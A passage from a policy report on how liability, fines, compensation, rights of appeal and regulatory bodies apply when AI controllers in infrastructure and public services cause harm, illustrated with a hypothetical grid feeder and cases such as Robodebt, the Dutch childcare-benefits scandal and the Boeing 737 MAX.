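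In the switching outage, an investigator could replay the decision with one change at a time. If the morning's record had shown 15:00, the policy would have chosen another route. If the policy had left more spare capacity, it would have moved fewer customers. If the filter had used live switch positions, it would have blocked the command. If the engineer had said no, the outage would not have happened. The Commission's draft treats an incident as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. All four faults meet that test, so an investigator cannot use it to tell which one matters most.

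The same test can also wrongly rule out faults that contributed to an outage. Suppose the policy would have moved too many customers even with both cables in service. Correcting only the record would not prevent the outage, and neither would correcting only the policy. An investigator who tried one correction at a time might conclude that neither fault was a cause. Testing every combination of four possible faults takes 16 replays, which is manageable in a simulator if the company kept every version of the software.

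The investigator has to replay the language model more times because its answers vary. If it wrote the wrong time in 40 of 1,000 runs, the investigator would have found a recurring weakness. A thousand correct answers would make the original error harder to explain, but would not prove that it came from outside the model. If the supplier had withdrawn that version of the model, the investigator could not run this test.

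When an engineer has approved a plan that led to an outage, the investigator can show the same screen to 20 other engineers who do not know about the outage. The original engineer cannot repeat the decision under the same conditions, because they now know what happened. If 18 of the 20 approve the plan, the screen or the procedure is probably at fault, and disciplining one person would leave the problem in place.

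The draft guidance limits a system's causal role to cases where the harm was not due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider could call an engineer's approval of a system's harmful proposal an unexpected error and argue that the incident needs no report. But people commonly approve the proposals of a system that is usually right, so a provider should expect such approvals.

A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how a safety board can deal with these overlapping causes. An Uber test car, which did not combine a language model with reinforcement learning, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with a bicycle. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and the person supervising the car had been looking at a phone. After a 20-month investigation of this one car and driver, the National Transportation Safety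 Board named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for doing too little to prevent its supervisors from becoming complacent.

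## Penalties, compensation and the right to object

Within weeks of the Arizona crash, Uber reached a private settlement with members of Elaine Herzberg's family. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The person supervising the car pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Punishment and compensation fell on different parties because different institutions handle them under different rules. When a public agency makes a wrongful decision, the decision also needs to be corrected. Someone mistakenly refused a disability benefit mainly needs the benefit, which a fine on the agency does not provide.

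### Fines under the AI Act

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets three ceilings for fines, which The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.99-101* summarises:

- €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for using AI in a prohibited way;
- €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches;
- €7.5 million or 1 per cent for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

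A provider that failed to build proper logs into a high-risk feeder controller would fall under the middle ceiling. For large companies, the maximum fine is the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. A grid company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower figure, which is €600,000 for a software firm with a turnover of €20 million.

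The July 2026 amendment extended the lower ceiling on fines to companies that have slightly outgrown the small and medium-sized category. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine fell from €15 million to €3 million. This protects growing businesses, but it ties the ceiling to the provider's size rather than the harm it could do, and a company of that size might supply controllers to fifty utilities.

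For the feeder these figures will stay theoretical until the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

Whether an authority can fine a city for misusing an AI traffic controller depends on the country, because Article 99(8) of the EU AI Act lets each member state decide how far public authorities can be fined (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). The city's lawyers would have to check national law, such as Germany's implementing act of 22 July, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). For the EU's own institutions, the Act caps fines at €1.5 million for prohibited uses and €750,000 for other breaches, much less than its general limits, according to the law firm CMS.

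Data-protection law leaves the same choice to member states, and the Netherlands allows such fines. In 2021 its data-protection authority fined the Dutch tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory handling of childcare-benefit applicants' data. Such a fine moves money between public accounts and is borne by taxpayers, so an order to stop using the system is probably the stronger sanction for a public body.

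If one corporate group makes both the model and the system built on it, the European Commission's AI Office may take over enforcement from the national authority, although national authorities remain responsible for some sectors. The EU's amendment lets the office impose daily payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that resists an investigation or ignores an order. For a group with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, that is up to €500,000 a day. The payments go to the EU budget and do not compensate households for damage such as a ruined refrigerator.

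### Reliability penalties and disallowed costs

In the United States, a company that breaks one of NERC's reliability standards can face a penalty of more than $1.5 million per violation per day. Actual penalties are usually far below the maximum, and some of the money may go into repairs. After the 2011 blackout in Arizona, California and Mexico, the Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility in California, agreed to a $12 million penalty and could spend $9 million of it on improving its own grid. Federal power agencies are better protected, because an appeals court held in 2014 that FERC could not make one of them pay a fine for breaking the standards.

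These penalties do not apply to the feeder, because NERC's standards mostly exclude local lines. The state commission, however, can refuse to let an investor-owned company charge customers for imprudent spending, so that shareholders pay instead. This may cost the company more than the penalties would. In 1985 New York's commission did this with about $1.4 billion of the cost of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island.

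Commissions normally ask whether a decision was reasonable given what the company knew, or should have known, at the time. A bad result alone is not enough to disallow a cost. In the earlier example, a retrained controller wastes $5 million of electricity a year. If the company tested the new policy carefully and corrected it once the losses appeared, customers would probably pay for the wasted electricity. If its engineers reported the losses in the first month and managers did nothing for two years, the commission could disallow most of the $10 million.

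Disallowance gives a utility a financial reason to keep the test results and decision logs that an auditor would want. It may also discourage useful experiments, since shareholders can lose the cost of a failed project but may gain little from a successful one. A commission can reduce that problem by approving a small pilot in advance and agreeing on the evidence needed to expand it. Disallowance works poorly against a municipal utility because it has no private shareholders, so its customers and local taxpayers would pay either way.

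### What the EU's product liability rules cover

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853), a person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computers or in the cloud. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, and also a company that develops a product for its own use, so a grid company that wrote its own controller would be a manufacturer.

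The new rules apply to products first sold or put into service from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products.

Many countries will probably miss the deadline. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their national laws, while twelve other countries had drafts. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December. The delay matters because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. An Austrian household suing a private software company would have to rely on existing Austrian law, which the court would interpret in line with the directive as far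 as it could.

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless it is used exclusively for work;
- loss or corruption of data that is not used for work.

The new directive does not cover the shop owner's freezers, because they are used only for business, but it does cover a freelancer's laptop used for both work and watching films. It also drops the €500 threshold for property damage, so a household can claim for a cheap microwave.

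### Learning, updates and proof

A manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that a product learned its dangerous behaviour after the sale. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

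Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product, but not if it came from software under their control, including an update or the lack of one needed for safety. The provider of the feeder's controller would therefore be liable for defects in the policy it retrained in November. It would also be liable for defects in the upstream model that changed in September if it had built that model into its product or agreed to the change. The existence of a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

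A substantial modification legally makes the controller a new product and restarts the ten-year limit on claims. A controller installed in 2025 could therefore come under the new directive after a major retraining in 2027. The directive applies according to when each unit went on sale, so it is stricter on this point than the AI Act, which lets a provider keep selling an old design for years without an assessment.

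The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Once the claim is plausible, however, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form that people can understand. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if there was an obvious malfunction.

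Another presumption is particularly helpful to claimants in AI cases. If a case is so complex that a claimant would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that claimants need not explain how the AI works. Defendants may try to rebut any presumption. Lanphear and colleagues note that Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive", which would make the presumption easier to use, and that it is unclear whether EU law allows this.

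A product that lacks legally required logging is also presumed defective. For the feeder, the AI Act will determine whether logging is required. A high-risk controller sold in 2028 without logs would trigger the presumption, but one that its provider had lawfully classified as low-risk would not, because no law required it to keep logs.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence held by the defendant and leaves access to anyone else's evidence to national law. In a case about a combined system, a household that sued only the provider might get the training records but not the meter readings, which the grid company holds, so it would be wise to sue both.

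Manufacturers are still not liable if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although Finland will continue to exclude this defence. A provider would struggle to use it if a day of simulation with the capacitor bank out of service would have exposed the defect.

### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025. The directive would have helped people making fault-based claims by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output. Claimants could have used these rules against operators as well as manufacturers, and for losses that product liability does not cover, such as those from discrimination.

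In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about reviving it. According to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026), Socialists and Greens called for AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation, because the Act regulates and punishes companies but gives an injured person no general right to damages. Since July 2026, consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions over breaches of the Act (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). That may help households, but not the shop owner, who is a business customer.

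### Suing a utility or a public authority in the United States

American law protects utilities from many of these claims. The leading case in New York, *Strauss v. Belle Realty*, arose from the blackout of July 1977, which left most of New York City without power for about 25 hours. Julius Strauss, aged 77, lived in a building whose water came from an electric pump. On the second day he went to fetch water and fell on the dark basement stairs. He had a contract with the utility, Con Edison, for his own flat, but his landlord held the contract for the shared areas.

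Although the courts had already accepted that Con Edison was grossly negligent, New York's highest court decided in 1985 that the company owed Strauss no duty for his injury on the stairs, because he was not its customer there. The judges feared that otherwise a single blackout could expose a utility to claims from millions of people. The decision keeps electricity cheaper and utilities solvent by leaving some injured people to bear their own losses.

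Customers themselves have a slightly better chance of compensation. Utilities' published terms of service, called tariffs, often exclude liability for ordinary negligence, and courts generally enforce these limits if the state commission has approved them. Customers must then prove gross negligence, a much more serious failure of care. A grocery company proved it after the 1977 blackout and recovered money for spoiled food and lost business. In the feeder case, one wrong time in a morning's record would probably not be gross negligence, but keeping a controller in service after ignoring alarms for weeks might be.

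The commission could change this balance when it reviews an AI controller. For instance, it could approve the spending only if the company agrees to pay for appliances the controller damages, up to a fixed amount per household, whether or not the company was negligent. The company could insure this capped risk more easily than an unlimited one.

Public bodies often have immunity as well. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Texas ruled five to four that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, although it is a private non-profit company. The ruling ended a claim over ERCOT's conduct during the winter storm of February 2021. Texas cities are generally immune from claims over a malfunctioning traffic signal unless they fail to repair it within a reasonable time after learning of the fault. This rule suits a broken lamp better than a learned policy, which can choose a dangerous action while all the equipment works.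 A driver would first have to persuade a court that the choice was a malfunction, then show that the city knew about it.

### Who could recover in the feeder example

A voltage of 1.054 would exceed the feeder's limit but damage very little. Suppose instead that a fault in the controller pushes the voltage to 20 per cent above nominal for several minutes and ruins appliances in 400 homes. A relay then cuts the power.

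In the EU, the simplest claim may concern the electricity rather than the AI, because electricity is itself a product under the directive. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the French grid company Enedis, that a network operator counts as a producer of electricity if it changes the voltage for delivery to customers. The ruling interpreted the 1985 directive, but its reasoning should carry over. A household could therefore argue that the grid company supplied defective electricity, and prove it with voltage readings, without knowing which part of the controller failed.

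| Who suffers the loss | European Union, under the new directive | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Household with a ruined refrigerator | Grid company; provider; possibly the upstream model's maker | Grid company, normally only for gross negligence; a claim against the provider is uncertain |
| Shop owner with ruined freezers | Nobody under the directive; contract or negligence law may help | As for the household |
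| Factory that loses a day's production but no equipment | Nobody under the directive; contract or negligence law may help | Grid company, if the factory is a customer and proves gross negligence |
| Tenant who falls on dark shared stairs | Possibly the provider, though causation is harder to prove; landlord under national law | Landlord; not the grid company, under *Strauss* |
| Insurer that has paid the household | Takes over the household's claim | Usually takes over the household's claim |

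Where several companies are liable under the directive, the household can demand the full amount from any one of them. The grid company could not pay less because the provider also made a mistake, and the provider could not pay less because an engineer approved a bad command. The companies can divide the cost among themselves afterwards. The maker of the upstream model would have a fair defence if its more cautious voltage ceilings were harmless in themselves and the harm arose because the provider's design could not handle them.

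Great Britain's law on driverless vehicles avoids some of this by naming one responsible company in advance. No similar rule exists for the feeder, so contracts largely determine who finally pays.

### Contracts that move the cost

If the 400 households each lose €600, the grid company may have to pay €240,000. Software contracts often cap the provider's liability at a year's fees. With a cap of €50,000, the grid company would recover at most that amount from the provider and pay the other €190,000, even if the provider's software caused the entire loss. Neither company can use the cap against the households, because the directive forbids contract terms that limit what an injured person can claim.

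The directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to pass claims back to a very small company whose software it builds into its products. This helps new firms enter the market. For larger suppliers, the validity of such an agreement depends on national law.

Other terms shift risk less visibly. A contract may require the customer to "review all outputs before use", which for the feeder would mean reviewing 288 commands a day. If something went wrong, the provider could say that the grid company broke the contract by not reviewing them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive would not help those customers, because it does not cover money lost without injury or damage to property or data.

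A company that builds on someone else's AI also needs information from the supplier. If the grid company connects an advisory tool to its inverters and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system, Article 25 of the AI Act obliges the original provider to help it comply. Under the July 2026 amendment, an original provider that fails to help can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. The same fine applies to suppliers of parts and upstream models who do not sign the required written agreement.

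The duty covers the help needed to comply with the AI Act but not the cost of an accident, and the original provider can avoid it by clearly ruling out high-risk use. Such a statement is easy for a supplier to make, so many suppliers will probably put it in their standard terms. A grid company should look for this statement before signing, while it can still choose another supplier.

Small water companies and towns have little bargaining power. Public buyers can start from the EU's model contract clauses for AI, updated in 2025, which cover matters such as documentation, logs and human oversight. But the clauses leave liability to the parties, so the buyer still has to negotiate the most expensive issue alone. If twenty towns bought a system together, they would have a better chance of getting a higher liability cap, notice of updates and the right to keep the old version.

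### The right to challenge a public decision

When an AI caseworker wrongly refuses someone a benefit, product liability does little for them because the loss is financial. They need the agency to reconsider. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, decisions to which the person has explicitly consented, and decisions authorised by a law, which must contain suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

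The word "solely" weakens the rule, because an agency could try to avoid it by having an official click "approve" on every draft. The Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on credit scores makes that tactic harder to defend. Records of how long officials spend on each file, and how often they disagree with the AI, would be the best evidence of whether officials actually make the decisions. The United Kingdom loosened its version of the rule in 2025 but kept the stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records, so a disability claim would normally still fall under them.

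People are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain how it used her data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. One way might be to show how different data would have changed the result. An agency could do this for the language-model caseworker by rerunning the claim with one fact changed.

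American claimants rely mainly on the constitutional right to fair procedure. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, an agency has normally had to offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. In 2016 a federal court ruled against Idaho over a formula that set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The state had at first withheld the formula as a trade secret, so people whose budgets fell could not tell what to challenge.

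### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not a language model or reinforcement learning. From 2015, the government compared the income benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. Where the two differed, it often divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The person owes nothing, but averaging the annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights shows A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, the calculation produces a false debt of A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total.

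Before Robodebt, staff did more of the checking themselves. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier and from employers that no longer existed. People who did not reply could receive a debt based on their average income.

Some people appealed, and tribunal members ruled as early as 2017 that averaging income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings in a higher court. It corrected the individual cases and kept using the method on everyone else. It did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

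The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in a class action. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Victims then sought more compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

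Appeals are a poor way to find every decision affected by the same error. If an AI caseworker wrongly refuses 2,000 people and one in ten appeals, 1,800 mistakes will remain even if every appeal succeeds. When an appeal exposes a fault in the system, the agency should have to find every decision that the same version made on the same basis and reopen it without waiting for the person to complain.

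### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands received childcare benefits in advance and had to show later that they had met the conditions. From 2013 the tax administration used a self-learning risk model to help select applications for closer checks. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then examined the selected files, but they often did not know why the model had flagged a particular family.

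A family that had received €10,000 but could not prove it had paid its own contribution of a few hundred euros might have to return all of it. Officials labelled many parents as fraudsters and refused them ordinary repayment plans. Parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages with most of the text blacked out.

They could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years and changed its position only in October 2019. An independent appeal therefore offers little protection if the judges accept the agency's reading of the law, and better software would not have solved that problem.

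A parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month. It promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, whatever the original debt, and more to those who could show greater losses. Almost 70,000 people applied, and the authorities have recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. The flat payment was quick to calculate, but officials had to reconstruct old files for the individual assessments, and many parents were still waiting for a final decision in 2025.

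## Which institutions should hold these powers

Dutch officials, judges and ministers could all have helped the wronged parents years before any of them did. Spreading power among several institutions therefore gives little protection if each relies on another's judgement. Five kinds of body could approve, audit or monitor the feeder's controller: the electricity regulator, a general AI authority, a regulator of the most advanced models, an accredited auditor, and the grid company itself, following voluntary standards. The electricity regulator has the best claim to decide on approval because it can consider the whole system in the place where it will run. It would need help from the others, mainly because few electricity regulators employ people who can examine a learned policy.

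### Sector regulators

The British government argued for sector regulators in its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on the grounds that the danger of AI depends on its use and that existing regulators know those uses best. A forecasting error of 5 per cent may be trivial for a shop ordering milk but serious for an electricity feeder close to its limit. Sector regulators can also use their existing powers over licences, prices and service quality without waiting for a new law.

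Critics doubt that regulators have the necessary skills. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, reported that expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies while the US government was trying to catch up. In 2024 the British government gave its regulators £10 million to build up their knowledge of AI, a sum that a parliamentary committee called "clearly insufficient".

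Some sector agencies have not known which AI their industries use. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed federal reports before a workshop at Georgetown University. The Energy Department's summary discussed AI that could help control energy infrastructure, but did not specify whether this was generative AI or an older kind. The Environmental Protection Agency's material on water was outdated and had few details. Microsoft paid for the workshop, but these gaps are easy to check in the agencies' own documents. New York's inventory of AI in utilities should give its commission better information than these agencies had in 2024.

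The skills gap matters less than it first appears, because staff who regulate voltage control need to understand control engineering, simulation and statistics more than how to build the most advanced general-purpose models. Regulators can also share the work. Suppose each of roughly 3,000 American electric utilities adopted one combined controller, and an expert took six weeks to review each one fully. The reviews would require 18,000 weeks of work, or a year's work for 400 people if each spent 45 weeks on reviews. But if the utilities chose from only 20 products, a central team could spend 30 weeks on each product, and local regulators could spend one week on each installation. The total would fall to 3,600 weeks, or a year's work for 80 people.

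A regulator with expert staff can still lack independence. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity into the reactor's lid, leaving about a centimetre of steel lining to hold in the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps inspectors at every plant, had considered ordering a shutdown by the end of 2001 but let the reactor run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that it did so largely because it wanted to spare the owner expense. An electricity regulator that wants both low bills and safe voltages could also be tempted to put cost ahead of safety, so its safety staff should be able to publish their advice even when the commissioners reject it.

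### A general AI authority

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a single expert agency that would classify algorithms by risk and approve the most dangerous ones before use, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. One agency could recruit specialists more easily than dozens of sector regulators and notice that a fault in a traffic system also affects a water company.

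The case for independent oversight is strongest in public services, where there may be no independent sector regulator. A ministry that runs a benefits agency has an interest in concealing the agency's mistakes. After the childcare-benefits scandal, the Dutch government created a unit within its data-protection authority to coordinate the oversight of algorithms. The unit began work in 2023 with a budget of €1 million, due to rise to €3.6 million by 2026. It looks for risks that cross sectors and helps other regulators work together, but does not replace them.

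An AI authority would probably know too little about any one service to approve systems alone. Its staff could find that an RL policy reacts badly to a missing meter without realising that the meter serves a hospital. One solution is to put both kinds of expertise in one organisation. Germany's government proposed its Federal Network Agency, which already regulates electricity networks, as the main authority under the AI Act. The engineers who know the grid and the staff who enforce the Act would have the same employer, though they would still need to work on the same cases.

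### How the EU divides the work

The AI Act required each member state to name, by August 2025, at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which oversees the outside assessment bodies. *EU's AI Act 'Teeth Pulled' by Digital Omnibus Deferring High-Risk Obligations* (Callahan, 2026) reports that only nine of the 27 countries had fully done so by June 2026, but it gives no source, so the figure is unconfirmed. For a company that needs to know whom to call, a safer starting point is the list of national contact points that Article 70 requires the Commission to publish, though the list would not show whether an authority has staff who can test a grid controller.

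The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It also has exclusive power over AI systems built on such a model by the same company or corporate group that made the model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July amendment. For these systems, the office receives serious incident reports and can demand information and inspect the company remotely or on site. It can recover its costs if it finds that a system breaks the rules. It is also responsible for the systems' conformity assessments, with some exceptions, but this may change little for infrastructure, where providers normally assess themselves.

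This division depends on who owns the parts, which has little to do with how dangerous the system is. The AI Office would supervise the feeder's controller if an AI company built it on its own language model, but the national authority would supervise an identical controller built by a small software firm on the same model. Two neighbouring grid companies could therefore report the same fault to different supervisors. The rule is still reasonable for a chatbot that one company sells in 27 countries, because one investigation can replace 27.

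Infrastructure may fall outside the AI Office's exclusive power, but this is uncertain. National authorities keep power over some sectors, and Orrick's summary does not list infrastructure among them, but a summary of a long amendment may omit an exception. A provider that makes both the model and the controller should check the list in Article 75. An exception would have clear advantages, because national authorities are closer to the grid and the energy regulator.

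Article 75(3) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also lets a national authority ask the AI Office to obtain information about an upstream model if the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without it. The office must reply within 30 days. That would be soon enough for an investigation of the feeder's September update, but too late for deciding whether to switch the controller off that afternoon.

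The July amendment moves some authority back towards sector law. Orrick reports that the Commission can limit the AI Act's application where product-safety law already contains equivalent requirements for AI, and that machinery now faces fewer duties under the Act. The feeder's controller would not benefit directly, because the Act classes it as high-risk for its use, not under a product law. But lawmakers could adopt a similar mechanism for energy if they wrote specific rules on AI control of networks.

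### A regulator for frontier models

Most American proposals focus on the companies that make the most powerful models. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of one of them, says, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). A serious fault in one upstream model could reach hundreds of utilities. Only the model's maker can inspect its training or correct it for everyone, so a regulator with power over that company could deal with the fault at its source.

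By 4 December 2026, three such bills were before Congress or in draft, and none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
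| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Each advanced model needs approval | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require them to keep a set level of human oversight. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. On present release schedules, a supplier could replace the feeder's upstream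 model several times before those measures start.

The FRONTIER Act has changed since its first version. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which set duties by developer size and included independent audits and incident reports. Its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, and has not formally joined the revised bill. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

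Whether federal law overrides state law is especially important for infrastructure. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged an earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its broad override of state AI laws would make it harmful on balance. Under such an override, a utility might have challenged a state commission's order, such as New York's AI inventory, by arguing that it was a state AI law. The December bills largely avoid that risk.

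A harder objection, raised in June by the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is that a federal framework relies on tests that do not exist. For example, there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, and the framework left CAISI to develop them later with the companies it would be evaluating. Supporters can fairly reply that evaluators inside the companies are the most likely to develop such methods, and that waiting for perfect tests would leave the companies in charge. A grid regulator has an easier task, because a meter can show whether a voltage exceeds 1.05 per unit.

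### Failures that a model regulator would miss

A regulator of models would probably approve the September update to the feeder's language model, because the new version made fewer mistakes on test documents. Its lower voltage ceilings caused a problem only in combination with that feeder and its RL policy. Government evaluators working at the AI company would have neither the feeder nor the policy, so they could run thousands of tests without producing the failure.

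Some upstream models might also fall outside the regulator's authority. The bills target advanced models and their developers, but Traffic-R1 is small enough to run on a single ordinary computer, and the RL policy on the feeder is much smaller. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that a proposal circulated in June also left most deployers outside its direct scope. Under such a law, the grid company could connect an approved model to its inverters without dealing with the model regulator.

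Liability under the SAFE AI Act might not close this gap. The Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In the switching outage, the language model wrote the wrong time, the RL policy chose the route, and an engineer approved it. The language model's developer could argue that its model took no action against anyone.

A model regulator could more easily find a weakness that many customers share. Suppose a model writes one record per feeder each morning and gets a time wrong in one record out of 1,000. A company with a single feeder would see the mistake about once every 2.7 years, and one with 20 feeders about once every 50 days. Across 50 companies with 20 feeders each, it would happen about once a day. A regulator could recognise the pattern within a week, but only if the companies reported rejected plans and corrected errors as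 well as outages, and someone compared all the reports.

Crichton and colleagues propose a central body to analyse AI safety and security problems across sectors. They found well-established channels for sharing news of cyberattacks but no clear equivalent for AI safety. A central body would help grid companies and the model regulator more than separate databases would. It would need standard reports that identify the model version, because 50 companies may use 50 different product names for systems built on the same model.

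Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, would go further. In August, it recommended that the president designate AI as critical infrastructure in its own right, which would bring incident reporting. It also recommended that CISA and CAISI coordinate on security standards. This makes sense for a model that many utilities depend on, but security standards protect the model from attackers, and the September update didn't involve one.

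### Accredited auditors

Independent auditors could give a regulator expertise that it cannot afford to keep on staff. One proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have the US Defense Department name some federally funded research centres as outside assessors of frontier AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish the criteria for "trusted partner" status after consulting the National Security Agency and CISA. Candidates include MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already work on sensitive government projects and would depend less on AI companies for income than a commercial auditor would.

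Their independence from government is weaker. A centre that depends on federal contracts might hesitate to criticise a controller that a federal agency has promoted. National-security work also differs from running a local grid, so an assessor might find a clever way for an attacker to deceive the language model but overlook an outdated map of the feeder.

The usual worry about commercial auditors is that they depend on the companies they examine. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, suggests how to reduce this dependence. It covered 473 industrial plants that had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. For some plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors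 were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

A sector regulator could use the same arrangement for AI. Grid companies would pay into a fund, and the regulator would assign the auditor and choose some tests for a second team to repeat. Pollution readings are simpler than the behaviour of a combined system, so the effect might be smaller. But the second team could cheaply repeat 100 of the auditor's simulated days, and an auditor who knew this would have good reason to run the simulations properly.

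### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators can also let a company's own employees certify its work on their behalf. This gives regulators access to people who know the product well, but it can fail badly, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. The software used fixed rules, with no language model or reinforcement learning.

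About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did work the FAA had delegated. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 per cent of such employees who responded reported possible undue pressure. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail at each activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff did not know about the change. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the documents given to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

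The feeder's controller could have the same gap if its language model, policy and filter each had a satisfactory report but no report covered the whole system. A late change, such as a wider range of permitted goals, could also make the earlier reports misleading. An approving body should therefore ask for one document that covers the complete system and receive every later change to the limits on what the system may do.

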